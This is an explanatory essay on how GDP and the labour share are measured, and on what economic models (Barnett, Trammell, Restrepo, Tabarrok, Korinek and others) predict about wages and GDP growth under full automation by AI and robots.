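# Can GDP keep growing while wages fall to near zero under full automation, and what would the figure then mean?

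## What does GDP count, and where do wages appear in it?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the final goods and services a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Governments use it to judge whether the economy is growing, and newspapers report it as a sign of how well a country is doing. Most households live mainly on earnings from work, so people tend to assume that when GDP rises, pay eventually rises too.

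Advances in artificial intelligence and robotics have put that assumption in doubt. If machines did nearly all the work, output could perhaps grow many times over while most households earned almost nothing from working. Whether the two can happen at once depends on who owns the machines and who buys what they make. It also depends on what statisticians add up when they compute GDP.

### Three ways of adding up the same bread

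An example economy has four businesses. A farmer grows wheat and sells it to a miller for $100. The miller grinds it into flour and sells that to a baker for $160, and the baker sells bread to households for $250. An oven maker builds one new oven and sells it to the baker for $50. For simplicity, the farmer uses saved seed and the oven maker digs its own clay, so neither buys any inputs. Each business pays wages, and its owner keeps whatever remains. In the table, "profits" means everything that goes to owners, including any rent and interest.

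| Business | Sales | Materials bought in | Value added | Wages | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | $100 | $0 | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Miller | $160 | $100 | $60 | $40 | $20 |
| Baker | $250 | $160 | $90 | $50 | $40 |
| Oven maker | $50 | $0 | $50 | $30 | $20 |
| Total | $560 | $260 | $300 | $180 | $120 |

Total sales come to $560, but that figure includes the wheat three times, first on its own and then in the prices of the flour and the bread. Statisticians have three ways to remove the duplication.

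The production approach to measuring GDP adds up each business's value added, which is the value of its output minus the cost of the materials and services it buys. The miller turns $100 of wheat into $160 of flour, adding $60. The four amounts of value added sum to $300.

Statisticians can also measure GDP by adding up spending on final goods, which are those that people consume, firms invest in or other countries import. Wheat and flour are intermediate goods here, because the miller and the baker use them up in making something else and the price of the bread already includes their value. Households spend $250 on bread and the baker spends $50 on an oven, which again makes $300. Whether a good is final depends on how it is used, so flour that a family buys for its own kitchen is a final good.

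They can also add up incomes. Workers receive $180 and owners $120, which again makes $300. The totals must match because any value added that a business does not pay to its workers stays with its owner.

A real country's accounts have more entries. Spending also includes government purchases and exports, minus imports, and the income side needs a line for sales taxes, which buyers pay but neither workers nor owners receive. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American figures, describes the three approaches as measurements of the same activity that should, in principle, give identical totals (BEA, 2026). In practice the spending and income data come from different sources, and the bureau publishes the gap between the two totals as a "statistical discrepancy".

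The spending total equals the production total even when some goods go unsold. Under the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook, output counts when the producer finishes it, not when a customer pays for it (draft 2025 edition, in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts 2025 full chapters*, 2024). If the miller ends the year with $10 of extra flour in the store, statisticians record an addition to inventories, which they class as investment. The totals therefore match by construction, and the match is not evidence that anybody wanted the goods.

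### Investment, wear and net product

GDP includes investment, meaning spending on lasting productive goods such as machines, buildings, software and robots. When the baker buys flour and an oven to make bread, GDP counts the oven but doesn't count the flour separately, because the flour is used up this year and its full cost is included in the price of this year's bread. The oven will last for years. If statisticians left it out, the company that made it would seem to have produced nothing, even after a busy year.

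The distinction between investment and intermediate purchases is partly a convention, and statisticians have changed it. BEA now treats software, research and development, and artistic originals as investment. Reclassifying purchases in this way raises measured GDP without any increase in production.

Counting the oven in full also creates a small duplication. The oven enters GDP once when its maker sells it and again, a little each year, in the price of the bread, because the baker has to recover its cost from customers. GDP is called "gross" because it does not subtract depreciation, the wear and obsolescence of existing capital. If the oven lasts ten years, it loses about $5 of value a year, and subtracting that gives a net domestic product of $295. In an older economy with many ovens, the new one might only replace $50 of wear on the others. Net domestic product would then be $250, the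 value of the bread.

According to the text in the UK Statistics Authority papers, value added should in principle be net of depreciation, because wear is a cost of production, and that cost can come to 10 per cent of GDP or more. The gross figure is still used because it is easier to estimate: nobody is billed for depreciation, so statisticians have to impute it. The 2025 rules give net measures more prominence than before and also deduct depletion, the using up of natural resources. Simon Kuznets, the economist who supervised the first official American estimates, had already treated national income and net product as the same thing in *Definitions and Scope* (1937). The difference between gross and net could matter a good deal in an economy where robots build robots, because much of the output might go on replacing worn-out machines.

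### The production boundary

Everything in the bread economy is for sale. Real economies also contain vegetable gardens, home cooking, state schools and pensions. Accountants use a dividing line called the production boundary to decide which of these count towards GDP.

The national accounts start from a general definition of production as an activity that a unit, such as a household, a company or a government body, controls and takes responsibility for, using labour, capital, and goods and services to produce output. Fish farming counts because someone runs the farm and owns the result, however much or little work that takes, whereas the growth of unattended fish in international waters does not. A factory with no staff would qualify for the same reason as the farm, as long as it had an owner who answered for it.

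GDP includes whatever people produce to supply to others, even illegal goods if they have buyers. It also includes goods that people produce for their own use, such as the grain a farming family eats, the firewood it collects, and the electricity from solar panels on its roof. It excludes most services that people produce for their own use, including the cooking, cleaning, and care for children and elderly parents that household members provide for one another.

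The UK Statistics Authority chapters give three reasons for counting goods that households produce for themselves but not services. A family can decide to sell part of a good harvest, but it can't cook its own dinner and then decide to sell the cooking. Household services also usually have no market price that could be used to value them. And since the official definition of an economically active person follows the same boundary, counting housework would make nearly every adult economically active and eliminate measured unemployment. Accountants make two exceptions. They count the work of paid domestic staff, valued at their wages, and the housing that owner-occupiers provide to themselves, as though the owners paid rent.

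These rules have odd results for machines. A family's own robot that grew vegetables would add to GDP, because vegetables are goods. If the same robot cooked the vegetables and washed up, that work would add nothing, just as a home dishwasher's work adds nothing now. A restaurant robot that did the same cooking for customers would add to GDP.

Government services such as state schools and policing have no sale price, so statisticians value them at the cost of providing them, adding up staff pay, materials and wear on buildings. Wages are therefore a direct part of the measured value of these services. If teachers' pay fell by half and nothing else changed, the schools' contribution to GDP at current prices would fall too, even though pupils had the same lessons.

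GDP excludes transfers, such as state pensions, unemployment benefits and gifts, because they move money from one person to another without paying for anything new. If the government in the bread economy taxed the owners $100 and gave the money to the workers, GDP would still be $300. The bread the workers bought with that money would count once. GDP excludes sales of existing assets for a similar reason. A rise in the price of a share or an old house may make its owner rich, but it is not output.

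GDP growth depends partly on what statisticians choose to count as production. Gregor Semieniuk, in *Growth Phantoms*, compares the official American figures with a narrower measure that the economists Anwar Shaikh and Ahmet Tonak built on the ideas of the classical political economists. Their scheme, which few statistical offices would adopt, treats banking, advertising, retail selling and guard work as using up output without creating any, and leaves out the imputed rent of owner-occupied homes. Between 1948 and 1989 official value added grew by 3.3 per cent a year after inflation, and the narrower measure by 2.9 per cent. Over those 41 years, the economy grew to 3.8 times its starting size on the official measure and 3.2 times on the narrower one.

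### Labour share, real wage and the pay identity

Wages appear in GDP only as part of the income total. The labour share is the fraction of total income that pays for human work. In the bread economy it is $180 out of $300, or 60 per cent, and in most rich countries it has been somewhat more than half. Computing it for a real economy takes some judgement, because a baker who owns the shop and also works in it has earnings that are partly pay and partly profit. National accountants record these earnings as "mixed income", and anyone calculating the labour share has to make an assumption about how to divide them.

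Suppose now that six people do all the paid work. Total pay is the labour share times GDP, so average pay follows from a single division:

average pay = labour share × GDP ÷ number of workers

With the numbers above, 0.6 × $300 ÷ 6 gives $30 per worker. The formula is true by definition, so it holds in any economy, whatever determines wages there. The real wage is what a worker's pay can buy, so if a loaf costs $5, a $30 wage is worth six loaves. If pay fell to $20 while the price of a loaf fell to $2, the real wage would rise to ten loaves. The formula therefore gives real pay only if GDP is measured in terms of the things workers buy. Statisticians face a separate problem in deciding how to weight the quantities of different goods when they calculate real growth, and this is hard when some prices collapse.

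The identity also shows that pay can fall while GDP grows only if the labour share shrinks faster than output per worker grows. Suppose GDP rises tenfold, to $3,000, with the same six workers. If the labour share drops from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, each worker still earns $30. If it drops to 0.6 per cent, each earns $3. These pay figures are averages over people who have work, so they can be high even when most adults have no job.

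The definition of GDP allows wages to be zero. Suppose machines replace all six workers, need no materials beyond those in the table, and leave every price unchanged. Value added is still $300, and so is spending, provided that the owners buy all the bread and the oven. Income is $0 of wages and $300 of profits. Whether four owners would want $250 worth of bread is a serious question about demand, but it does not affect the arithmetic. In the formal accounts, the owners' part is what remains after employees' pay, taxes on production and depreciation, so when pay falls to zero, the owners' part grows by the same amount.

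National accounts already include some output produced with little or no paid work. When a family lives in its own house, statisticians estimate a rent and add it to GDP, although nobody earns a wage for supplying the shelter. Electricity from a rooftop solar panel is similar once the panel is installed. These are small parts of an economy in which most output still involves paid work.

Full automation here means that machines can produce everything people buy, each unit at a lower cost than the human labour it would otherwise take. If a baker's labour costs $3 a loaf, a machine that bakes good bread for $4 a loaf does not meet this definition. A machine that does it for $2 meets it for bread, but full automation requires the same for haircuts, surgery, bridge design and the building of the machines themselves. An economy in which machines did nine tenths of all tasks would fall short. The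 definition concerns only costs, so it leaves open whether people would go on working and what anyone would pay them.

### Kuznets's warning

The American accounts began as the Depression deepened, when there were no reliable figures on the economy as a whole. BEA's *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020) recounts that Senator Robert La Follette obtained a Senate resolution in 1932 for a study of national income. Kuznets, then at the National Bureau of Economic Research, led the study, and the Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934) credits him with the final estimates and the text.

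Kuznets warned readers about his own numbers in the opening pages. A nation's welfare, he wrote, "can scarcely be inferred" from a measure of national income. Policy Research in Macroeconomics' *GDP*, an essay on the origins of the measure, reproduces several of the other passages. He noted that he had left out the unpaid work of family members. He objected to the common inference that a 30 per cent fall in national income meant a 30 per cent fall in welfare, or that a country with twice the income of another was twice as well off. Such statements could be true, he wrote, only "when qualified by a host of 'ifs'". According to The Guardian's *The man who invented GDP*, he later tried to shift attention from output to income and its distribution, but failed because Cold War governments wanted to know how much the Western powers could produce.

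## When would full automation push wages to near zero?

A firm deciding whether to hire someone compares the pay with what that person would add to its output. Economists call this addition the marginal product of labour. If one more baker would raise a bakery's value added by $30 an hour, the owner gains from hiring only if the wage is below $30. If the baker earns $25, other bakeries will offer more, so competition pushes the wage towards $30. An employer with few rivals can pay less, but the wage still tends to rise and fall with the marginal product.

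The marginal product of labor can be tiny even where output per worker is huge. An automated bakery with one attendant might sell 50,000 loaves a day, yet a second attendant would add nothing. Wages under full automation therefore depend on how much one more person adds when machines can already do everything that person can do.

### A thousand times more workers, the same factories

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, starts from a textbook formula for a country's output:

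Y = A L^a K^b

Y is GDP, L is the amount of labour, K is the capital stock (factories, roads, tools) and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. If a is 0.6, 1 per cent more labour raises GDP by roughly 0.6 per cent. The wage is the output that one more unit of labour adds, which is a × Y ÷ L.

Barnett defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as technology that can replace a human worker in any task, so an AI worker counts in L just as a person does. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, and firms deploy so many AI workers that L rises 1,000-fold while capital and technology stay the same. GDP rises by 1,000^0.6, or about 63-fold. The wage is multiplied by 63 ÷ 1,000, a fall of about 94 per cent, so someone on $50,000 a year would then earn about $3,200. The wage falls because each tool and each mile of road is now shared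 by 1,000 times as many workers, so one more worker adds very little to output.

The pay identity gives the same answer. Labour of both kinds still receives 60 per cent of GDP, but people supply only a thousandth of that labour, so their share falls to 0.06 per cent. Their share is 1,000 times smaller and GDP is 63 times larger, so their pay falls to about a sixteenth of its old level. Technology would have to improve about 16-fold to keep the wage from falling.

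Barnett thinks AI could grow faster than other capital for a while, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would require lengthy planning and permitting. But he calls this simple version of the argument imprecise, because AI workers could also build factories and do research, which would raise K and A. If K rose 1,000-fold along with L, GDP would rise 1,000-fold and wages would stay the same. Similarly, two identical Earths would produce twice as much as one, but each worker would have the same tools as before.

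Land, however, is a fixed factor, an input whose supply cannot expand. Barnett adds it to the formula with its own exponent, which in a competitive economy equals land's share of income. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of economic models, puts the share of all natural resources below 5 per cent. The last row of the table uses 5 per cent.

| What changes besides the 1,000-fold rise in labour | GDP | Wage |
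|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 times larger | down 94% |
| Technology improves 16-fold | 1,000 times larger | unchanged |
| Capital also rises 1,000-fold | 1,000 times larger | unchanged |
| Capital also rises 1,000-fold, but land is fixed | 708 times larger | down 29% |

At that weight, land lowers wages only slowly. Labour and capital would have to grow by a factor of 100 billion billion to cut the wage by 90 per cent, and a 41 per cent improvement in technology would undo the fall in the last row. Wages would fall much faster if firms found land hard to replace. Land's share of income would then rise as machines multiplied, and Trammell and Korinek show that it would approach 100 per cent while output levelled off. In that case wages would fall towards zero, but GDP would also stop growing.

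Barnett argues that technology cannot improve for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down, as scarce land did before the Industrial Revolution. Wages had a floor then because hungry populations shrank, which made labour scarcer. If AI can do all the work, the floor is the cost of running the AI, which may be well below the cost of feeding a person.

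Barnett guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These are personal judgements, not outputs of the formula. The 20-year guess has to depend on the shortage of factories and roads, because land at its present weight would lower wages too slowly. The guesses cover only pay, and people could still live on dividends, welfare or charity. He develops this point with two co-founders in *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published on the blog of a company with a commercial interest in automation.

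### When owners can build more of everything

Wages need not fall to near zero even if a robot can do a person's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that a kilowatt-hour would then produce a great deal of value, so the owners of power stations would charge a great deal for it. Their gain need not lower wages. A flood of robot typists would lower typists' pay, but robots would lower wages across the whole economy only if they left each person with less to work with.

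He notes that in nearly all models, full automation would greatly raise output and cut labour's share of it. Wages are the product of the two, so they could rise or fall. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the locals, wages return to their old level once investment has supplied everyone with tools. If the newcomers have different skills, the locals as a group gain from trading with them, although workers in some occupations lose.

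That comparison assumes that tools catch up with the number of workers, but owners may prefer to build robots. In Trammell and Korinek's model, a unit of capital can become either a tool or a robot worker, and owners shift capital between the two until both earn the same return. If the exponents stay at 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for tools, and robots become 1,000 times cheaper than when they were first worth building, owners build so many that tools per worker, human or robotic, fall 1,000-fold. The wage drops by 94 per cent, just as it did when nobody could add tools. GDP rises about 25-fold at once and keeps rising with each new investment, but that investment no longer raises pay because owners divide it between tools and robots in the same proportion as before. General improvements in technology also push the wage up, but at these numbers it would rise overall only if they came at more than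 0.4 times the rate at which robots get cheaper.

Robots may also differ slightly from people, so that a mixture of the two works better than either alone. Plentiful machines then make human work more valuable. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1 per cent. In the standard model with an elasticity of 2, a 100-fold rise in output from better and more plentiful machines raises the wage tenfold, even though workers' share of income falls to a tenth of what it was. With land earning 5 per cent of income, wages would keep rising unless the elasticity exceeded 20. Much of the answer therefore depends on whether a model assumes that people and robots are perfect substitutes.

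Trammell warns economists not to relax at this point, because capital can move away from the uses that help workers. Suppose some factories run on robots alone and some workshops combine people with equipment. When robots improve, each dollar of capital earns more in the factories, so owners move capital out of the workshops until only the most valuable tools remain. With an exponent of 0.4 on workshop equipment, a tenfold improvement in robots cuts the wage by 78 per cent, and a 1,000-fold improvement cuts it by 99 per cent. GDP grows throughout, and the wage falls even without a land shortage. Wages rise only if the workshops' own technology improves more than two-thirds as fast as the robots. In the comments below his post, Trammell told Barnett that this effect might make him the more pessimistic of the two, though he declined to predict how wages would turn out.

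### Paying the worker what the computer would cost

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) treats computing power, or compute, as the most important input. In its model, each piece of work takes either a person or an amount of compute that depends on the kind of work. For physical jobs, compute stands for a bundle of inputs that includes energy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, assumes that AI can eventually do all work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

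He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay the same size while everything else grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests that this kind includes arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps the work of academic economists.

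Since the number of people is limited, a growing economy ends up using compute in all bottleneck work. The wage of a person who does such work then equals the value of the compute she saves. Suppose it takes 50 units of compute to replicate an electrician's year of work, and one more unit adds $1,000 to output wherever firms use it. Hiring the electrician frees 50 units, so competing firms will pay her $50,000. If compute later grows 1,000-fold, GDP also grows about 1,000-fold, because in the long run Restrepo describes, each unit still adds $1,000. The electrician still saves 50 units, so she earns the same $50,000. A potter doing supplementary work earns less than the cost of the compute that would replace her, because at any higher wage somebody would automate pottery.

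The wage therefore stays above zero, but it can be very small for people whose skills take little compute to copy. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, uses rough figures of 100 trillion operations to replicate an hour of cognitive work and a billion trillion for an hour of physical work. By Restrepo's rule, someone who could do only the cognitive work would earn a ten-millionth of the electrician's pay, or half a cent a year. These figures are illustrative, and anyone able to retrain as an electrician would do so, but nothing in the rule keeps wages high enough to live on.

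Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If 1 per cent of workers moved to a zone without AI and returned to the old methods, they would produce and earn what they did before AGI. A competitive economy already gets the most it can from its workers, so the move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore have been adding, and so earning, at least as much before they left.

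The proof fails if the zone needs land or energy, because it would have to outbid the data centres for them. Restrepo answers that AGI would help expand the supply of both. He adds that even with fixed land, the sum of wages and land income would still rise. Wages could still fall within that total, which would leave workers who own no land worse off.

Pay can also drop suddenly. While only people can do an essential job, they earn a premium for being scarce. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, illustrates this with six coders whose customers want far more than six people can make. Each coder earns 1.49, in units where running one copy of an AI costs 1, or about six times the 0.25 they could get by staying out of production. Once AI can do the job, firms can copy it for the cost of its compute, which removes the premium. In Restrepo's model, if automation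 was limited by software, pay drops to replacement cost on the day AI can do a worker's last remaining task.

The 0.25 also matters, because people with benefits, savings or relatives to fall back on will refuse work that pays less than they can get without it. Near-zero wages might therefore show up in the statistics mostly as people without jobs.

### Labour income on the way to full automation

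Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, examine the transition to the end state Restrepo describes and who finances it. Building robots and data centres takes savings, and some of those savings come out of wages. Edhan and Hellman define breakaway as the point at which owners of capital and AI save enough from their own income to maintain the machines and extend automation without workers' savings. An economy can reach breakaway while people still do much of the work. After breakaway, automation can still be funded even if wages collapse.

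Whether wages do collapse is a separate matter. In their model, AI does a growing fraction of the economy's tasks and the fraction that needs people shrinks towards zero. Close to that limit, three rates determine what happens to total labour income:

growth of labour income = gain from tools that help people + gain from the rest of the economy − rate at which human tasks disappear

Labour income falls to zero if the amount by which the loss of tasks exceeds the two gains, added up over the years, grows without limit. It stays above some positive floor if that total never passes a fixed ceiling.

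Suppose the fraction of tasks done by humans shrinks by 10 per cent a year, and AI tools add 3 per cent a year to labour income from the remaining tasks. Ordinary capital grows by 10 per cent a year and the AI workforce by 20 per cent. With a capital exponent of 0.4 and an elasticity of substitution of 2 between human and AI labour, this growth in capital and AI adds another 6 per cent a year to labour income. Labour income then shrinks by 1 per cent a year while GDP grows by 16 per cent. If capital grew by 15 per cent a year instead, labour income would grow by 1 per cent.

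The outcome depends on how easily AI replaces people. In Edhan and Hellman's model, a larger AI workforce raises labour income if the elasticity is below 1 divided by the capital exponent, or 2.5 here, and lowers it if the elasticity is higher. With an elasticity of 5 and everything else as in the first case, labour income would shrink by 7 per cent a year, halving every decade.

Pay in the remaining jobs could still rise. A job bundles several tasks and needs a person until machines can do all of them. If every job had ten core tasks drawn at random, 9.6 per cent of jobs would still need someone after machines had taken over 99 per cent of tasks. Near full automation, the loss of tasks reduces labour income and the number of human jobs at the same rate, so it does not affect average pay per job. In the first case above, that average rises by 9 per cent a year while total labour income falls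 towards zero. If the number of people looking for work stays constant, the wage per person also falls towards zero. Edhan and Hellman do not estimate any of these rates, so their condition can help decide what to measure but is not a forecast.

### Does comparative advantage protect pay?

Economists often answer worries about automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain when each specialises in the work for which it gives up least, even if one of them is better at everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith makes this argument in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). In his example, a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the hour. Moving the compute from engineering to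 medicine would lose $1,000, so the human doctor keeps the job.

The doctor's pay depends on how much compute an appointment takes. Suppose programmers cut it to a thousandth of a gigaflop, while a gigaflop still earns $2,000 in engineering. An AI appointment then costs $2 in lost engineering. An hour with the human doctor is worth a fifth as much to the patient, so nobody will pay more than about 40 cents for it, even though the doctor may still have a comparative advantage in medicine.

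Smith replies to such objections that abundance makes society richer, which raises demand for AI and so the value of the other work it would give up to do a person's job. For the doctor's wage to recover, the value of a unit of compute would have to rise nearly as fast as the compute needed for an appointment fell. In Restrepo's model it settles at a constant instead. Restrepo also argues that trading partners need not both specialise, correcting a common reading of David Ricardo, the economist who set out the principle of comparative advantage. When one partner is much larger, it produces both goods, and its costs set the prices at which the smaller one trades. In an economy with far more compute than human brainpower, compute is the larger partner.

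The guarantee is also weak, because trade only leaves each party at least as well off as it would have been alone, and a person with no land or tools can produce almost nothing alone. Suppose feeding a worker takes a third of an acre, and data centres and solar farms have bid rent up to $30,000 an acre per year. Her food then costs at least $10,000 a year. If her work is worth $5,000 a year, she gains by selling it but still cannot afford enough food. Barnett describes the same danger, with a growing AI population pushing up the price of farmland.

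Smith concedes much of this. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but urban land and human care had more profitable uses, and the horse population collapsed. He argues that comparative advantage protects people only while a constraint specific to AI limits its supply. Chips might be such a constraint, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. Energy and land would not, because people need them too, and he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of either. The remaining disagreement is factual, about whether chips or energy and land will limit AI first.

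### What would keep wages rising

All these models assume that machines can do every essential job, or come ever closer to it. Bara considers what happens if machines can never do some of the physical work that growth requires, however much compute is available. Labour's share then settles at a positive level, which is one half in his example, and wages rise along with GDP. But if that work can be automated with enough compute, labour's share eventually goes to zero. Bara assumes that compute grows by 22 per cent a year, which makes physical work automatable after about 92 years. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the capacity of the world's Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months over the past six years. At that pace, physical work would become automatable after about 22 years.

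Human work can also produce the data that AI needs to take it over. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI learns from the data that production generates. When the economy strongly needs tasks that AI does badly, it produces more of them, which supplies the missing data, and wages eventually stagnate. Work that buyers value because a person does it, such as the live concerts in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, would be harder for AI to copy.

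| Assumption | The wage holds or rises | The wage heads towards zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and buildings | They keep pace with the number of human and machine workers | Robots multiply much faster, because they are easier or cheaper to build |
| Direction of technology | Workplaces that use people improve almost as fast as robot-only ones | Robot-only production improves much faster and draws capital away |
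| Land and energy | They stay a small cost, and technology offsets their scarcity | Machines bid them away from people |
| Human and machine work | They differ enough to complement each other | They are nearly perfect substitutes |
| Essential work | Machines can never do some of it | Machines can do all of it |

A severe enough shortage of land or energy would push wages to near zero, but it would also stop GDP growth. GDP can most easily keep growing while wages fall to near zero when owners can keep adding robots and have less and less reason to buy tools for human workers.

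## Would labour's share of income collapse, and would pay fall with it?

Labour's share of income could collapse under automation without pay collapsing too, though people often treat the two predictions as one. In an essay for Forethought, Trammell compares workers to Italians, who receive a small share of world income because the rest of the world earns far more than Italy does. Yet Italian workers earn more than they would if Italy were alone on the planet. Similarly, machines could outnumber people and leave them with a tiny share of a huge economy, but still well paid.

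Labour's share and pay could both collapse, but this isn't guaranteed. In Restrepo's model, labour's share collapses but the electrician's pay holds steady. If robot-only factories draw capital away from human workshops, both collapse. The effect on pay depends on how much GDP grows while labour's share shrinks.

### The break-even rule

Total pay is labour's share multiplied by GDP, so if the share halves, GDP must double to keep total pay the same. Pay could be higher than today's and still lower than it would have been without AI, because the economy would have grown anyway.

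In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok uses the stricter comparison. He supposes that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2 per cent a year and labour would receive 60 per cent of GDP. If AI raised growth to 5 per cent, GDP after ten years would be 34 per cent larger than on the no-AI path. Labour's share could then fall to about 45 per cent before workers as a group earned less than they would have without AI. With 10 per cent growth, it could fall to 28 per cent.

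By the same division, if labour received 1 per cent of income, GDP would have to be 60 times its no-AI level for workers to earn as much as they would without AI. The table shows how long the economy would take to grow that much under Tabarrok's assumptions.

| Labour's share falls to | GDP needed, relative to the no-AI level | Years at 5% growth | Years at 10% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
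| 45% | 1.33 times | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 30% | 2 times | 24 | 9 | 3 |
| 10% | 6 times | 62 | 24 | 7 |
| 1% | 60 times | 141 | 54 | 17 |

Workers lose if labour's share falls faster. If it fell to 1 per cent in 20 years while GDP grew by 10 per cent a year, GDP would be nearly seven times as large as today, but total pay would be 89 per cent lower than today and 92 per cent lower than it would have been without AI.

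Tabarrok also puts numbers on three views of AI. A pessimist in the style of the economist Daron Acemoglu expects little growth and a small fall in labour's share, to 56.6 per cent, which would leave workers as a group about 5 per cent worse off than without AI. Optimistic economists, including Tabarrok, expect 4.1 per cent growth and a share of 51.4 per cent, which would leave workers about 5 per cent better off. A technological optimist in the style of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects 10 per cent growth and a share of only 22.9 per cent. Total labour income would then be about 19 per cent lower than without AI, though almost the same as today. Tabarrok stresses that this loss would be only about 5 per cent of GDP, because the economy would be so large.

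### An unchanged total

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's institute, models three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030, without saying how likely each one is. In the extreme scenario, AI takes part in about half of the tasks that cognitive workers performed in 2025. It does 90 per cent of that work without a person, and no new human tasks appear. Labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent, and GDP is 32.4 per cent above its no-AI level. Since 45 per cent of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60 per cent of the no-AI economy, total labour income ends up only 0.5 per cent above the no-AI path, while income from capital is 81 per cent above it.

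The total includes large losses for some workers. Korinek and colleagues separate cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) from all others. The cognitive wage is 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been, and there are 21.5 per cent fewer cognitive jobs than in mid-2026. Together these cut the group's total pay by 31 per cent. Wages in other occupations are 34 per cent higher, because employers in the growing economy need more builders and nurses than they can quickly find. Unemployment reaches 11.9 per cent overall, and nearly 18 per cent among people who started in cognitive work.

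Tabarrok thinks time would ease much of this, since an accountant who retires need not retrain, and a young person can choose nursing instead. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok, 2026) reran the model over ten years and found that workers as a group fell short only in the modest scenario, where AI adds little to growth. But the model was not designed to run that long. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics. Anthropic's guide to the model for general readers, *What will our economic future look like?*, also acknowledges this limit. Manual wages rise in the model because machines cannot do manual work. Under full automation machines could do it, and displaced office workers could not move into those jobs.

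The result also depends on how quickly the economy can add the capital AI needs to take over tasks. If capital is scarce, its owners can charge more for it, which uses up part of the saving that would otherwise raise wages. Korinek and colleagues assume in their main results that the capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the price of renting it. If it grows by only 1 per cent, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 per cent below the no-AI path. If investors supply any amount of capital at the old return, the average wage ends up 30 per cent above it. Labour's share differs much less than pay does, at 41 per cent in the first case and 49 per cent in the second.

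The worst case for workers combines a lot of automation with little growth. Korinek and colleagues give an example in which GDP rises by 7.2 per cent and labour income falls by about the same percentage. In their example, replacing people with AI saves only a moderate amount, and capital is scarce. Trammell called this a narrow window in a June 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks a machine good enough to replace a whole profession would probably also make the economy grow very fast, unless it was only "a hair more productive" than the people it replaced.

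### A vanishing share with rising pay

Over longer periods, labour's share could tend to zero while pay rose without limit. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, prove this for an economy with many goods and occupations. In their model, savers can keep buying more machines, but a worker has one body and can only add skills to it. As households save, machines multiply faster than human skills and become cheap relative to wages. Firms then replace people in one occupation after another.

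Robots also have to become cheap. If making them always took human work, rising wages would keep them expensive. Ray and Mookherjee therefore assume that once machines are cheap enough, firms find it worthwhile to use robots to produce robot services. They also assume that some households are patient enough to keep saving, and that people do not shift their spending towards human work as they get richer. Under these assumptions, every occupation eventually becomes worth automating. At any given date, though, robots may not yet have taken over some occupations, and workers move into those.

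Pay rises without limit if certain essential occupations still use a little human work, and if that work stays productive enough even when robots do nearly all the rest. If the cost of changing occupation is also limited, everyone's wages rise. Labour's share of income can still fall towards zero. Suppose pay grows by 2 per cent a year and income from capital by 5 per cent, starting from shares of 60 and 40 per cent. After a century, pay is seven times its starting level and labour's share is 8 per cent. After two centuries, pay is 52 times its starting level and the share is less than half of 1 per cent.

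Whether labour's share would fall to zero is disputed. The economist Thomas Piketty predicted that inequality would keep growing as the rich accumulated capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argued that he was probably wrong about the past but that AI would make him right about the future. In the past, capital such as hammers lost value when there were too few workers to use it, which held inequality down, but robots would do the work of those missing workers. The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a fall from 60 to 30 per cent is very different from a fall to zero. A fall to zero requires either that people have no advantage left in any task, or that capital grows for ever relative to labour.

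Capital can grow for ever only if each new machine earns enough to persuade somebody to pay for it. If savers want a 5 per cent return, a $100,000 robot that loses a tenth of its value each year must bring in $15,000 in its first year, and one that loses 40 per cent a year because better models appear must bring in $45,000. Rapid progress in AI therefore raises the income each machine must earn, even as it makes workers easier to replace. Ray and Mookherjee's main model avoids this problem by assuming that machines wear out at a constant rate. Albrecht adds that capital has historically been a poor substitute for labour. That is weaker evidence against Ray and Mookherjee, because robots in their model can come to do people's tasks themselves, so labour's share falls towards zero even when firms in each industry find it hard to swap capital for those tasks.

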